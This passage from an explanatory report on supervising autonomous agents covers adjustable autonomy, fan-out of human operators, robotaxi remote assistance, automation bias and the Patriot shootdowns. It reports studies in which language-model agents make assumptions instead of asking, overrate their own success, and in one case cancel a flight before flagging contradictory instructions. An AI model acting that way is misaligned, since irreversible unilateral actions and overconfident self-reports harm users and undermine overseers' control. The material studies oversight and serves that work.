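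This is real use over a long period, which is rare in research on adjustable autonomy. But the developers were among the users, and they compared the new version only with their memory of the old one. They acknowledge that user feedback is too subjective to establish whether Friday's decisions were the best possible. Some people adapted to the agent by coming to meetings a minute or two early, in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting. Users also felt they had less privacy, because Friday posted their location on a web page. In *Electric Elves*, a retrospective on what went wrong, Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) discuss privacy again, along with the social norms of an office.

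Higher stakes don't always mean that an agent should ask more often. Scerri and colleagues varied the penalty for rescheduling and counted the states in which their agent, Friday, would ask. The number rose at first and then fell. When the penalty was small, mistakes didn't matter much, so Friday acted alone. When it was very large, Friday could be confident that it shouldn't reschedule, so it didn't need to ask either. Giving more weight to other people's time produced the same rise and fall, because the risk of a slow reply eventually became too great. An operator who wants to be asked about every important decision has to add a rule, because the agent's calculation doesn't guarantee it.

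Scerri, Sycara and Tambe (2004), in *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination*, later applied transfer-of-control strategies to many drones with a few people, and reported initial results.

### Do language-model agents know when to ask?

Many current agents can ask their users questions. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether four language models did so at the right time. They took 300 existing tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries, and removed or obscured information the agent needed. For example, one task asks for the number of "quick" pit stops in motor racing without defining "quick". Each task has three to five such gaps, 1,131 in total, and the agent usually discovers them only as it works.

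The agent could question a simulated colleague, a language model with a list of the missing facts. If a question addressed one of the gaps, the colleague supplied the answer. Otherwise it replied that the question was irrelevant. The table gives the share of tasks that each agent completed in at least one of three attempts, first with all the information and then when it had to ask:

| Model | Queries, full information | Queries, must ask | Software, full information | Software, must ask |
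|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

The models failed in different ways. On the database tasks, GPT-5.4 asked about only 23% of the gaps and made assumptions about the rest. Gemini found 59% of them, but nearly two thirds of its questions were irrelevant. Claude did best. It found 61% of the gaps, and just over half of its questions were relevant.

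The completion rates somewhat understate the agents' judgement, because missing one gap is enough to fail a task. An agent with an 80% chance of finding each gap would find all four in a typical task only about 41% of the time. The share of gaps found is a better measure, but it is still low. Training can improve it. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for relevant questions, it asked better questions and completed more tasks, and the gains carried over from one type of task to the other.

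The simulated colleague always answers, so the experiment tests whether agents notice that they need help, but not what they do when no help comes. The first version of Friday often asked when it should have, but it had no good plan for when no answer came.

The timing of a question also matters. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of nearly identical tasks, one in which the agent should act and one in which it should refuse or ask for clarification. On average, the models were right 80.6% of the time when they should act but only 59.1% when they should hold back. The best model handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, by which time a question was of little use to the traveller.

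The models were also no more likely to hold back when a task required changing something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, than when it only required writing a report. Friday's calculation included a high penalty for wrongly cancelling a meeting, so the new version asked before cancelling one. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that language models, by themselves, don't reliably take the harm from such mistakes into account.

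### What the older model takes for granted

A developer who wanted to give a language-model agent Friday's calculation could obtain some of the inputs. An organisation can measure how quickly its staff answer questions, and somebody can estimate how much harm an hour's delay would do. EQ_A, the quality of the agent's own decision, is harder to estimate. Friday made only four kinds of decision, and its developers could estimate how well it made them from the user's location and the harm each mistake would do. A language-model agent may face a new kind of decision with every task, so it would have to estimate its own reliability.

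Current agents are bad at judging whether they will succeed. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some that succeeded 22% of the time predicted 77%. Estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than those from a standard review afterwards, even though the agents had less information. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports overconfidence in every model it tested on 1,140 programming tasks.

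Overconfidence of this size could lead an agent to act when it should ask. In the example of the late user, if a correct decision is worth 50 and a wrong one nothing, Friday's average of 10 from deciding alone means it is right 20% of the time. If it believed it was right 77% of the time, it would value its own decision at 38.5, which is more than the value of any strategy that involves asking. It would therefore act immediately and get 10 on average instead of 28.25.

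If an agent were overconfident by the same amount on every task, a developer could correct for it, but the agent's confidence would still have to distinguish good attempts from bad ones. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) measures this with a score that is 1 if confidence is always higher on attempts that succeed and 0.5 if it is no better than chance. Small, untrained agents scored about 0.83 early in their attempts when the comparison was between different tasks, so their confidence partly reflected which tasks were hard. But between attempts at the same task, their confidence at the first step scored only 0.40 to 0.53. Such an agent might be able to identify which tasks to hand over at the start, but it couldn't yet tell whether a particular attempt would fail.

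Newer theory keeps much of the older reasoning. *Learning to defer*, a method that *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes, trains a system to minimise the expected value of

(1 − *r*) × (the agent's loss) + *r* × (the person's loss + *c*)

where *r* is 1 if the system hands the decision over and 0 if it doesn't, and *c* is the cost of asking. Under this rule, an agent shouldn't necessarily ask where it is most uncertain, because the person may be no better at that decision. It should ask where the person's advantage exceeds the cost. The formula contains no waiting time and no chance of silence, so it is closer to the single choice of the first Electric Elves than to the strategies that replaced it.

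*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models the wait for an answer when several agents share one person who is only sometimes available. In each period, an agent can search existing records for the missing information, do work that doesn't depend on the answer, or send the person a question. For example, an agent building a sales report might need to know which time zone defines a business day, but it can organise the records in the meantime. In the model, an agent with more of this other work may ask sooner, presumably because it loses less by waiting, and this increases the demand on the person.

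## How many agents can one person supervise?

Researchers call the number of agents one person can supervise at once the *fan-out*. It depends mainly on how long each agent can work alone and how much of the person's time the agent needs when it can't. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, expressed this relationship as a formula for robots. The same arithmetic applies to drones, driverless taxis and a developer's coding agents.

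### Neglect time and interaction time

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from how a robot's performance declines after its operator turns to something else. In their example, a robot drives in a given compass direction until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. *Neglect time* is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum. *Interaction time* is how long one intervention takes to bring performance back up.

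If the neglect time is NT and the interaction time is IT, each robot takes up a share IT / (IT + NT) of the operator's attention. The fan-out FO is the inverse of that share:

FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

Suppose a robot can work alone for 60 seconds (its neglect time) and each intervention takes 15 seconds. After helping one robot, the operator has time to help four others before the first needs help again, so one person can supervise five robots (the fan-out). If the operator has to steer a robot continuously, its neglect time is close to zero and the fan-out is one.

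Neglect time depends on the environment and the operator as well as the robot. It is shorter when obstacles are closer together, and when operators don't trust the robot, because they intervene before it needs them. A designer could lengthen it by making the robot drive more slowly, which would improve the fan-out but get less done. A long neglect time can also require a long interaction time. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes instructions in formal logic. It might work alone for hours, but writing the instructions could take so long that the operator would be worse off.

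Policies change the neglect time too. Suppose each of TIGER's trucks works for 20 minutes between questions and the supervisor needs a minute to answer each question. The formula gives a fan-out of 21. If a new permission requirement makes the trucks ask after every five minutes of work, the fan-out falls to six. A supervisor who adds such rules one at a time might not notice how much they reduce the fan-out.

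Interaction time is hard to measure because the operator spends most of it thinking. Olsen and Goodrich divide it into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do, and expressing the plan as a command. They suspect that understanding the situation limits fan-out the most, since the operator has to do it again after switching robots. Understanding the situation also gets harder as robots are added, so an interaction time measured with one robot will make fan-out look too high.

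Software can choose which robot the operator attends to by directing them to whichever one seems to need help most. But if it measures need by lack of progress, it will keep sending the operator back to a robot with a broken wheel, when it may be best to abandon that robot.

Since nobody can observe when an operator is thinking about a particular robot, Olsen and Goodrich suggest calculating interaction time from fan-out. They give the operator more robots than one person can handle, count how many are performing acceptably at any moment, and use the average as the fan-out. Interaction time is then NT / (FO − 1). If the robots can work alone for 60 seconds and the operator keeps four of them going, each intervention takes 20 seconds, even if the operator uses the controls for only 10. Olsen and Wood use the same approach in *Fan-out*.

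### Waiting for the operator

The formula gives a theoretical maximum. With five robots in the example, the operator works without a pause, and the robots have to ask for help in turn. In practice, two robots will sometimes need help at the same moment, and one of them has to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added a waiting time, WT:

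FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each robot in the example waits 15 seconds for attention, the fan-out drops from five to 60 / 30 + 1 = 3. The waiting time includes time in the queue and time before the operator notices that a robot needs help. The time the operator spends working on the robot's problem is already part of the interaction time.

Waiting time depends on the number of robots, so a figure from one team can't be applied directly to a team of a different size. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers. The averages are still 60 and 15 seconds, but both times vary randomly, following an exponential distribution (a standard assumption in queueing theory). The table also assumes that the operator notices every request immediately.

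| Robots | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait | Fan-out with this wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 7 seconds | 3.7 |
| 4 | 69% | 12 seconds | 3.2 |
| 5 | 80% | 19 seconds | 2.8 |

The robots' waiting time implies that one operator can supervise three of them but not four. Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, four robots would be just acceptable and five would be too many.

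The correction is rough, since it counts a robot's waiting time as time the operator spends, although a robot usually waits because the operator is helping another one. Cummings and Mitchell present the formula as an upper limit on how many vehicles an operator can manage, not as a prediction of how many they will.

### Experiments with drones

In past simulations, operators controlled from 1 to 12 aircraft or from 1 to 8 ground vehicles. The ranges are wide partly because some simulations left more work to the operator than others.

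Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared manual control, management by consent and management by exception in a target-finding task where one person supervised one to four simulated vehicles. They also varied the reliability of the computer's advice. Management by consent had clear performance advantages over the other two methods.

This is surprising under the fan-out formula, which accounts for the operator's time but not the quality of the decisions. Approving every action takes longer than letting most of them through, so based on time alone, management by exception should let the operator supervise more vehicles. But when the operator is too busy to veto a bad action, the result is worse even though the operator spent less time.

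Cummings and Mitchell's own experiment looked at where the waiting comes from. Each participant supervised four simulated drones that attacked a series of targets within fixed time windows. The drones flew themselves, while the participant changed their routes and schedules when something unexpected happened. Each participant had one of four versions of the software:

| Version | What the computer did |
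|---|---|
| Manual | Listed the schedule as text, along with the next expected action |
| Passive | Showed the schedule as a coloured timeline |
| Active | Also highlighted periods when several drones would need the operator at once, and recommended changes |
| Superactive | Showed the timeline, and armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds |

Twelve people took part, three for each version. Most were military officers or trainees, and nine had flown aircraft, but none had operated real drones. After at least 90 minutes of training, each completed two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a change of plan and the other with 13.

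On average, the drones waited 81.5 seconds while the operator worked on their problem, 35 seconds in the queue, and 263.7 seconds because the operator hadn't noticed that they needed attention. In the busier session, unnoticed problems accounted for 72% of all waiting. Typical cases were a drone circling its target because the operator had forgotten to fire, and a drone flying into a danger zone while the operator did nothing.

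The active version was supposed to reduce the operator's workload, but it had some of the longest waits. Participants became so absorbed in smoothing out the busy periods predicted by the computer that they lost track of the drones. The recommendations also contributed to this, since fixing one conflict in the schedule sometimes created another.

Cummings and Mitchell then put the measured times from the busier session into both formulas. Including waiting time reduced the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the version. The reduction was smallest for the superactive version, but even with that version, operators failed to notice when a drone needed a new plan.

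Management by exception came out best here, but this doesn't directly contradict Ruff and colleagues. Cummings and Mitchell didn't test management by exception against management by consent, because their software had no version in which the computer prepared each shot and waited for approval. They also compared predicted capacity, while Ruff and colleagues compared performance.

There are stronger reasons to be careful with the percentages. Cummings and Mitchell acknowledge that three people per version is very few. Everyone supervised four drones, so the study calculates how many a person could handle but didn't test anyone with two or eight. It does show fairly well that an operator's attention can run out before their time does, and Olsen and Goodrich's formula includes time but not attention.

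### Calling plays

One way to raise fan-out is to let the operator give higher-level instructions. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman developed an interface called Playbook, modeled on a sports team's book of rehearsed plays. A coach can call a play by name because the players already know it, and can add a detail or change a player's part if necessary.

In Playbook, the operator and the machines share a model of tasks that divides large tasks into smaller ones. For example, a play for searching an area might be to divide up the area, fly to each part, scan it and report. An operator in a hurry can leave all the details to the drones, while one with more time or a particular worry can set the route for one drone and leave the rest to them. The plays resemble the plans in TRAC's library, but the operator chooses the plan in Playbook, while the supervisor in TRAC mostly restricts which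 plans the agents choose for themselves.

A play can improve both parts of the fan-out formula. Neglect time gets longer because a robot can do more work before it needs another instruction, and interaction time per robot gets shorter if the operator assigns one play to several robots at once.

*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments with a simple version of Playbook. Participants supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag against an opponent with the same number of robots. They could call plays, direct robots manually by setting points on a map, or do both.

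In the first experiment, participants won more often and finished faster with the delegation interface when they couldn't predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. In the second, participants did best when they could switch freely between plays and manual control, but they also reported a slightly higher workload, presumably because they had to decide which to use.

The third experiment compared eight interfaces. Some limited participants to certain kinds of commands, or let them give plays only to individual robots or only to groups. Others were more flexible. The flexible interfaces led to better performance with four robots, but not with eight.

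The last result matters most for fan-out. Playbook helped people supervise four robots better, but that doesn't mean it would help them supervise more robots. This may be because plays make it easier to give instructions but not to find out which robot is in trouble, which gets harder as the team grows. The game was also much simpler than a military or rescue operation. A later review of this research by Perceptronics Solutions (2007) noted that only a few experiments had studied how people supervise unmanned vehicles.

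### Robotaxis and their assistants

Driverless taxi companies have far higher ratios of vehicles to people than any of these experiments. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had 3,000 vehicles in February 2026 and about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time, or roughly 43 vehicles for each assistant. The vehicles drove over four million miles a week, so each assistant on duty covered around 340 miles of driving an hour.

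Waymo can reach this ratio because its assistants respond to requests instead of watching the cars. When a car encounters an ambiguous situation, it contacts the pool of assistants, and the first available one with the right training answers. That assistant may next help a car in another city. Pooling makes better use of people than assigning 43 cars to each assistant, since no assistant sits idle while another has a queue.

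Waymo's assistants have less authority than the supervisor in TIGER. Under one of TRAC's consultation requirements, the agent must use the value the supervisor chooses. A Waymo assistant might tell a car whether a road is closed or suggest a path around an obstacle, but the car decides whether to follow the advice.

Companies differ in how far an assistant can go beyond advice:

- At Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, assistants can't drive a vehicle remotely at all, according to Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*.
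- Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey describes one tool with which a specially trained assistant could move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour. The company had never used it outside training.
- Tesla's assistants can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

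All the companies Markey questioned said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. In his report, he doubts this because of a case the National Transportation Safety Board investigated. A Waymo car had passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The car's ability to reject advice evidently didn't protect against the assistant's mistake. Assistants can easily make such mistakes when they answer within seconds about a street they have only just seen on a screen.

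The ratio of cars to assistants isn't enough to determine Waymo's fan-out, which also depends on how often the cars request help. All seven companies refused to give Markey that number. Waymo argued that it would be a poor measure of how well its cars drive, because the car resolves the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers. It also said that requests per mile had fallen substantially, but gave no figures. If Waymo is right, the cars often don't need the assistants' answers, but someone must still be available for the requests where the answer matters.

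Like Friday with its meetings, a vehicle needs a plan for when no one answers. Aurora requires its trucks to remain safe in that case, for example by pulling off the freeway. This works well for one truck, but it doesn't solve the problem of a city full of vehicles that have all pulled over or failed to find a place to do so.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the outage affected 130,000 customers at one point, and that Waymo's cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

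Waymo's cars treated a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes requested confirmation from an assistant that it was safe to go, as Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) explains. Such requests make sense when one light fails, but the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage caused "a concentrated spike in these requests", according to a Waymo statement quoted in eWEEK's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*. The resulting backlog delayed some answers and added to the congestion.

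SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports from a later hearing that at least three Waymo vehicles hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. The surge in requests also slowed Waymo's answers on the hotline that police and firefighters use to get a car moved. Smart Cities Dive reports that the company eventually told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

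The average number of vehicles per assistant is a poor guide to the staff needed when requests surge. In an invented example, a company has 1,000 vehicles, each vehicle sends one help request an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. That is 30,000 seconds of work an hour, enough to keep about 8 people busy, with each serving about 120 vehicles. If every vehicle sends requests ten times as often, the company needs about 83 people, and each can serve only about 12 vehicles.

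Suppose the company has hired 12 assistants instead of 8 to leave some slack. Together they can answer 1,440 requests an hour. If a car can't continue without an answer, during the surge it drives for six minutes, requests help, and waits about 35 minutes for its turn. At any moment, around 850 of the 1,000 cars are waiting. Waymo's cars can often resolve their own requests, so the real delays may have been much shorter, but the example shows how quickly a surge can use up spare capacity.

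Ordinary variation in demand wouldn't cause such trouble. If the 1,000 cars ask at random and independently, the number of requests in an hour will usually be within about 6% of the average, because busy moments for some cars coincide with quiet ones for others. A large fleet is easier to staff than a small one in this respect. A power cut, however, gives every car in the area the same problem at the same time. Cummings and Mitchell state that their model is for independent vehicles, so it doesn't apply to the San Francisco case.

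Waymo changed when its cars ask for help, since it could hardly keep ten times as many assistants on duty for rare emergencies. According to Reuters' *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025), the company said it had set up its confirmation checks during early deployment and was now refining them to match its current scale. It was also giving the cars information about power cuts so they could proceed "more decisively". In terms of fan-out, this lengthens the neglect time when assistants have the least time to spare. It also removes a human check at blacked-out junctions, so the change is an improvement only if the cars judge those junctions well by themselves.

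Cummings, who had co-written the study on waiting times 17 years earlier, told Reuters that robotaxi companies should need additional permits once their fleets exceed a certain size, to make sure they can deal with large-scale failures. Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on automated vehicle safety, agreed and said an earthquake would have been a bigger test than the power cut.

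## Do supervisors notice when the machine goes wrong?

Supervisors often miss problems even when they have time to spare, as Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment suggested.

A supervisor can fail in three ways, which people often treat as one. Suppose a computer controls the temperature of a chemical reactor, and a cooling pump slowly loses power. The operator may not be looking at the display. She may look and see a normal temperature and a cooling valve that is nearly wide open, but not realise that the computer is opening the valve to make up for the weak pump. Or she may work this out but not have time to start the spare pump before the reactor overheats. An alarm would help if she isn't looking, but it would help less if she misreads the display, and not at all if she has no time left to act.

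### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic explanation of why automation makes such failures likely. She starts with a designer who considers operators unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operator keeps whatever the designer couldn't automate, which usually includes watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

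Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may control the plant like a beginner. If the plant then responds oddly, the operator can't easily tell whether the fault or their own clumsy correction caused it. They also take over when something has already gone wrong and the job takes more skill than usual.

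Diagnosing a fault requires knowledge, and people retain that knowledge by using it. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, and classroom teaching without practice is a poor substitute. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time depended on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills.

The operator also has to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over within seconds knows much less about the state of the process.

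According to the vigilance studies that Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention on a source of information for only about half an hour if very little happens there. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, and somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve the attention problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

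Engineers often install a computer because it can make decisions faster than a person and take more factors into account. Even an attentive operator then can't check each decision as it happens, and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But if human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decision, it may not be good enough to approve it. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". That is true when the only way to check an answer is to do the work again, but too strong when a decision is easier to check than to make. For example, an operator can see that a route runs through a lake, even if they couldn't have planned a better one.

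*Ironies of Automation* draws on other people's studies and contains no new experiment. A recent medical study supports its claim about fading skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in workload or in the patients may explain some of the drop.

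### Experiments on missed failures

*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested whether people stop checking a machine that seems dependable. In a simple flight simulation, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The system sometimes missed faults, which the participants had to catch. Over four 30-minute sessions, the system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

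Participants with the variable system caught about 82% of its failures, while those with the constant system caught only about 33%. The gap appeared after roughly 20 minutes. It disappeared in another group that only monitored the gauges and caught nearly every failure, so the failures were visible. Participants who had other work to do and a consistent system presumably looked at the gauges less often.

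Automation can still be worthwhile when supervisors miss two thirds of its failures. Suppose a person working by hand makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, and a computer makes 10. A supervisor who catches a third of the computer's mistakes leaves about seven, far fewer than 50. One who catches 82% leaves about two. Whether the difference between seven and two matters depends on how bad each mistake is.

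A supervisor can look at a display without understanding it. Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher, divides *situation awareness* into perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next (summarised in Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005, *The Human Side of Automation*). In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested how automation affects these parts. Participants made navigation decisions for a car trip at five levels of automation, from no help to full automation by an expert system. The system then failed, and they had to decide alone.

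People who had worked under full automation took longer to decide after the failure. They had perceived the basic information about as well as the others but understood less of what it meant. The loss was smaller at intermediate levels of automation, where people still took part in the decision. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was passively receiving a decision rather than working it out. This result connects two of the failures, since poor understanding before the breakdown made people slower after it.

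*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved, but situation awareness and performance when the automation failed both got worse. The harm was most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information and began to recommend or choose actions, which is the boundary between analysis and decision in the four-stage model.

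Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such models describe real work. They tested licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scale simulator and found no such trade-off, which is a reason not to assume that experienced crews doing realistic tasks would show one. But a simulator study lasts hours or days, so it can't show how much skill these operators would lose after ten years of supervising automation.

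Greater reliability may also make the remaining failures more harmful. Hawley and colleagues cite an experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman in which the more reliable the automation had been, the worse people did after it failed, perhaps partly because they had more reason to trust it.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. The Army asked the Army Research Laboratory to find out how Patriot crews had come to shoot down friendly aircraft. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s.

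*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes Patriot's two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the operator has to authorise each shot (management by consent). In automatic mode, the system fires unless the operator stops it (management by exception). Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and targets are easier to confuse.

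Hawley's early studies suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable for use against aircraft, and the first guidance told units not to use it. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to handle every step. Crews used the automatic mode against them in the 1991 Gulf War, and its apparent success encouraged the Army to trust it. A year later Hawley wrote a paper warning of the dangers, but it had little effect.

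The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March when Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Tornado's flight path fitted the programmed criteria, and the aircraft didn't answer the electronic signal that prompts aircraft to identify themselves. The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have.

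The crew's screen showed a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification request and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's transponder had lost power without warning the aircrew. The battery could also have checked for a simpler code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded those codes. Most of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring unit. The crew therefore couldn't see the wider air traffic, which might have helped them recognise the aircraft as friendly.

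The operators had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had focused on recognising general types of threat rather than identifying false alarms. They fired, and a US Central Command investigation found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

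The Patriot crew in the Tornado case were watching the screen and even made a check. Looking more carefully at the symbol wouldn't have shown them a Tornado. They needed a reason to doubt the computer, a second source of information, and more time to use it. The general who asked for Hawley's study spoke of a "lack of vigilance" among Patriot operators, but that describes this case poorly.

**The F/A-18.** After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any shot, so units left their computers in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. In Hawley's 2017 account, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile on the radar. The officer directing the battalion's defence, intending only to prepare, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." A ready launcher in automatic mode fires at the target, and one did. The interceptor's own seeker searched for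 a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18.

Accounts differ on how this began. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says the system misclassified the aircraft itself as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, gives a similar account but warns that there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

According to the 2017 account, the officer either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure what this meant. An Army board found that he had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers this hindsight. The officer may never have understood the state of the system well enough to act in time.

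### Why the crews trusted the computer

Even a very accurate classifier can give many false warnings when most of the objects it classifies are friendly. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in a month when coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the computer correctly identified every enemy missile but mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would give about four false warnings and nine correct ones, so nearly a third would be wrong. That error rate is hypothetical, but two of the 11 actual Patriot engagements by US units, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft.

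The crews could have known that the system was fallible. Hawley reported in 2007 that a series of operational tests had revealed misclassification problems. Developers hadn't fully fixed them, and the information hadn't reached operator training. The Army's inquiry criticised that training for teaching "rote drills" instead of judgement. Inexperienced people also often held key positions. The crews tended to accept the machine's output without adequate checking, a tendency called *automation bias*. Hawley therefore traces this bias to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

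*Machine Failing* (2024) puts more weight on how the military buys software. It attributes Patriot's malfunction to a disconnect between the Army's users and its software contractors, and argues that a better Army culture couldn't have prevented it. This is partly compatible with Hawley's account, because a malfunction and the decision to act on it are separate events. Better software might have prevented the false warning, but a better-trained crew might also have questioned it.

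### Ways to keep the supervisor effective

One remedy is to involve the operator at the decision stage, where the meta-analysis found the greatest harm from automation. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes how the Army did this by adding a feature called Weapon Safe to Patriot. When it is on, the system can't engage a target without an operator's explicit consent.

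Consent takes time, however. After the second shootdown, the Air Force required its own authorisation for every Patriot shot. Hawley says this effectively took the system out of combat, because a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get authorisation. He still considers a high degree of automation necessary against a mass missile attack. Consent also adds little if the approver sees only the computer's conclusion and has no other basis for refusing. According to the British inquiry, the crew that shot down the Tornado launched the missile themselves, relying on a symbol and an unanswered signal.

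Another approach is to give the work back to the operator from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) used the same kind of flight simulation as the 1993 study and returned the engine gauges to manual control for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. When the automation resumed, these participants caught more of its failures than people whose gauges had stayed automated. Bainbridge had already suggested a short period of manual control in every shift. She advised against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, an idea the 1993 result might encourage, because operators would stop trusting it.

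Better displays can help with both attention and understanding. Bainbridge recommends alarms for rare events, but too many flashing lights confuse the operator. She also says an automatic system should "fail obviously". In the reactor example, the system could raise an alarm when the valve has opened unusually far, without waiting for the temperature to rise. If people have to check a computer's individual decisions, the computer should use a method and speed they can follow, even if another method would be more efficient. An interface that works well in normal conditions may hide the start of abnormal ones. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

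The crews lacked reasons to doubt the machine, and training them on its failures would provide some. After 2003, the Army added incidents like the shootdowns to Patriot training and taught operators how to question the system's classifications. Hawley's team also demonstrated longer, coached practice on difficult cases with an operational unit. He reports positive results but gives no figures, and the Army did little to adopt the method. In 2017 he wrote that similar incidents still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

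Training on simulated faults is limited because instructors can't simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore recommends teaching general problem-solving strategies, not just specific responses. She adds that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice on the job.

None of these remedies works if operators have too little time to think. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge wants a reliable automatic response. She says that if engineers can't provide one and a failure would be unacceptable, they shouldn't build the process. For somewhat slower failures, operators can give themselves more time with a response they have practised until they can do it without thinking, such as stabilising the plant before they look for the cause.

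### Do the findings apply to people who check AI?

A doctor reading a diagnosis from a language model usually has more than a minute and can reread it. This reduces the danger of understanding too late, but the doctor may still accept a wrong answer.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed a course on using AI, six written cases each with advice from a language model. Half of the doctors received correct advice on every case. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three cases. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged about 85% in the first group and 73% in the second. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both received correct advice, the gap on the other three was about twice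 the overall gap.

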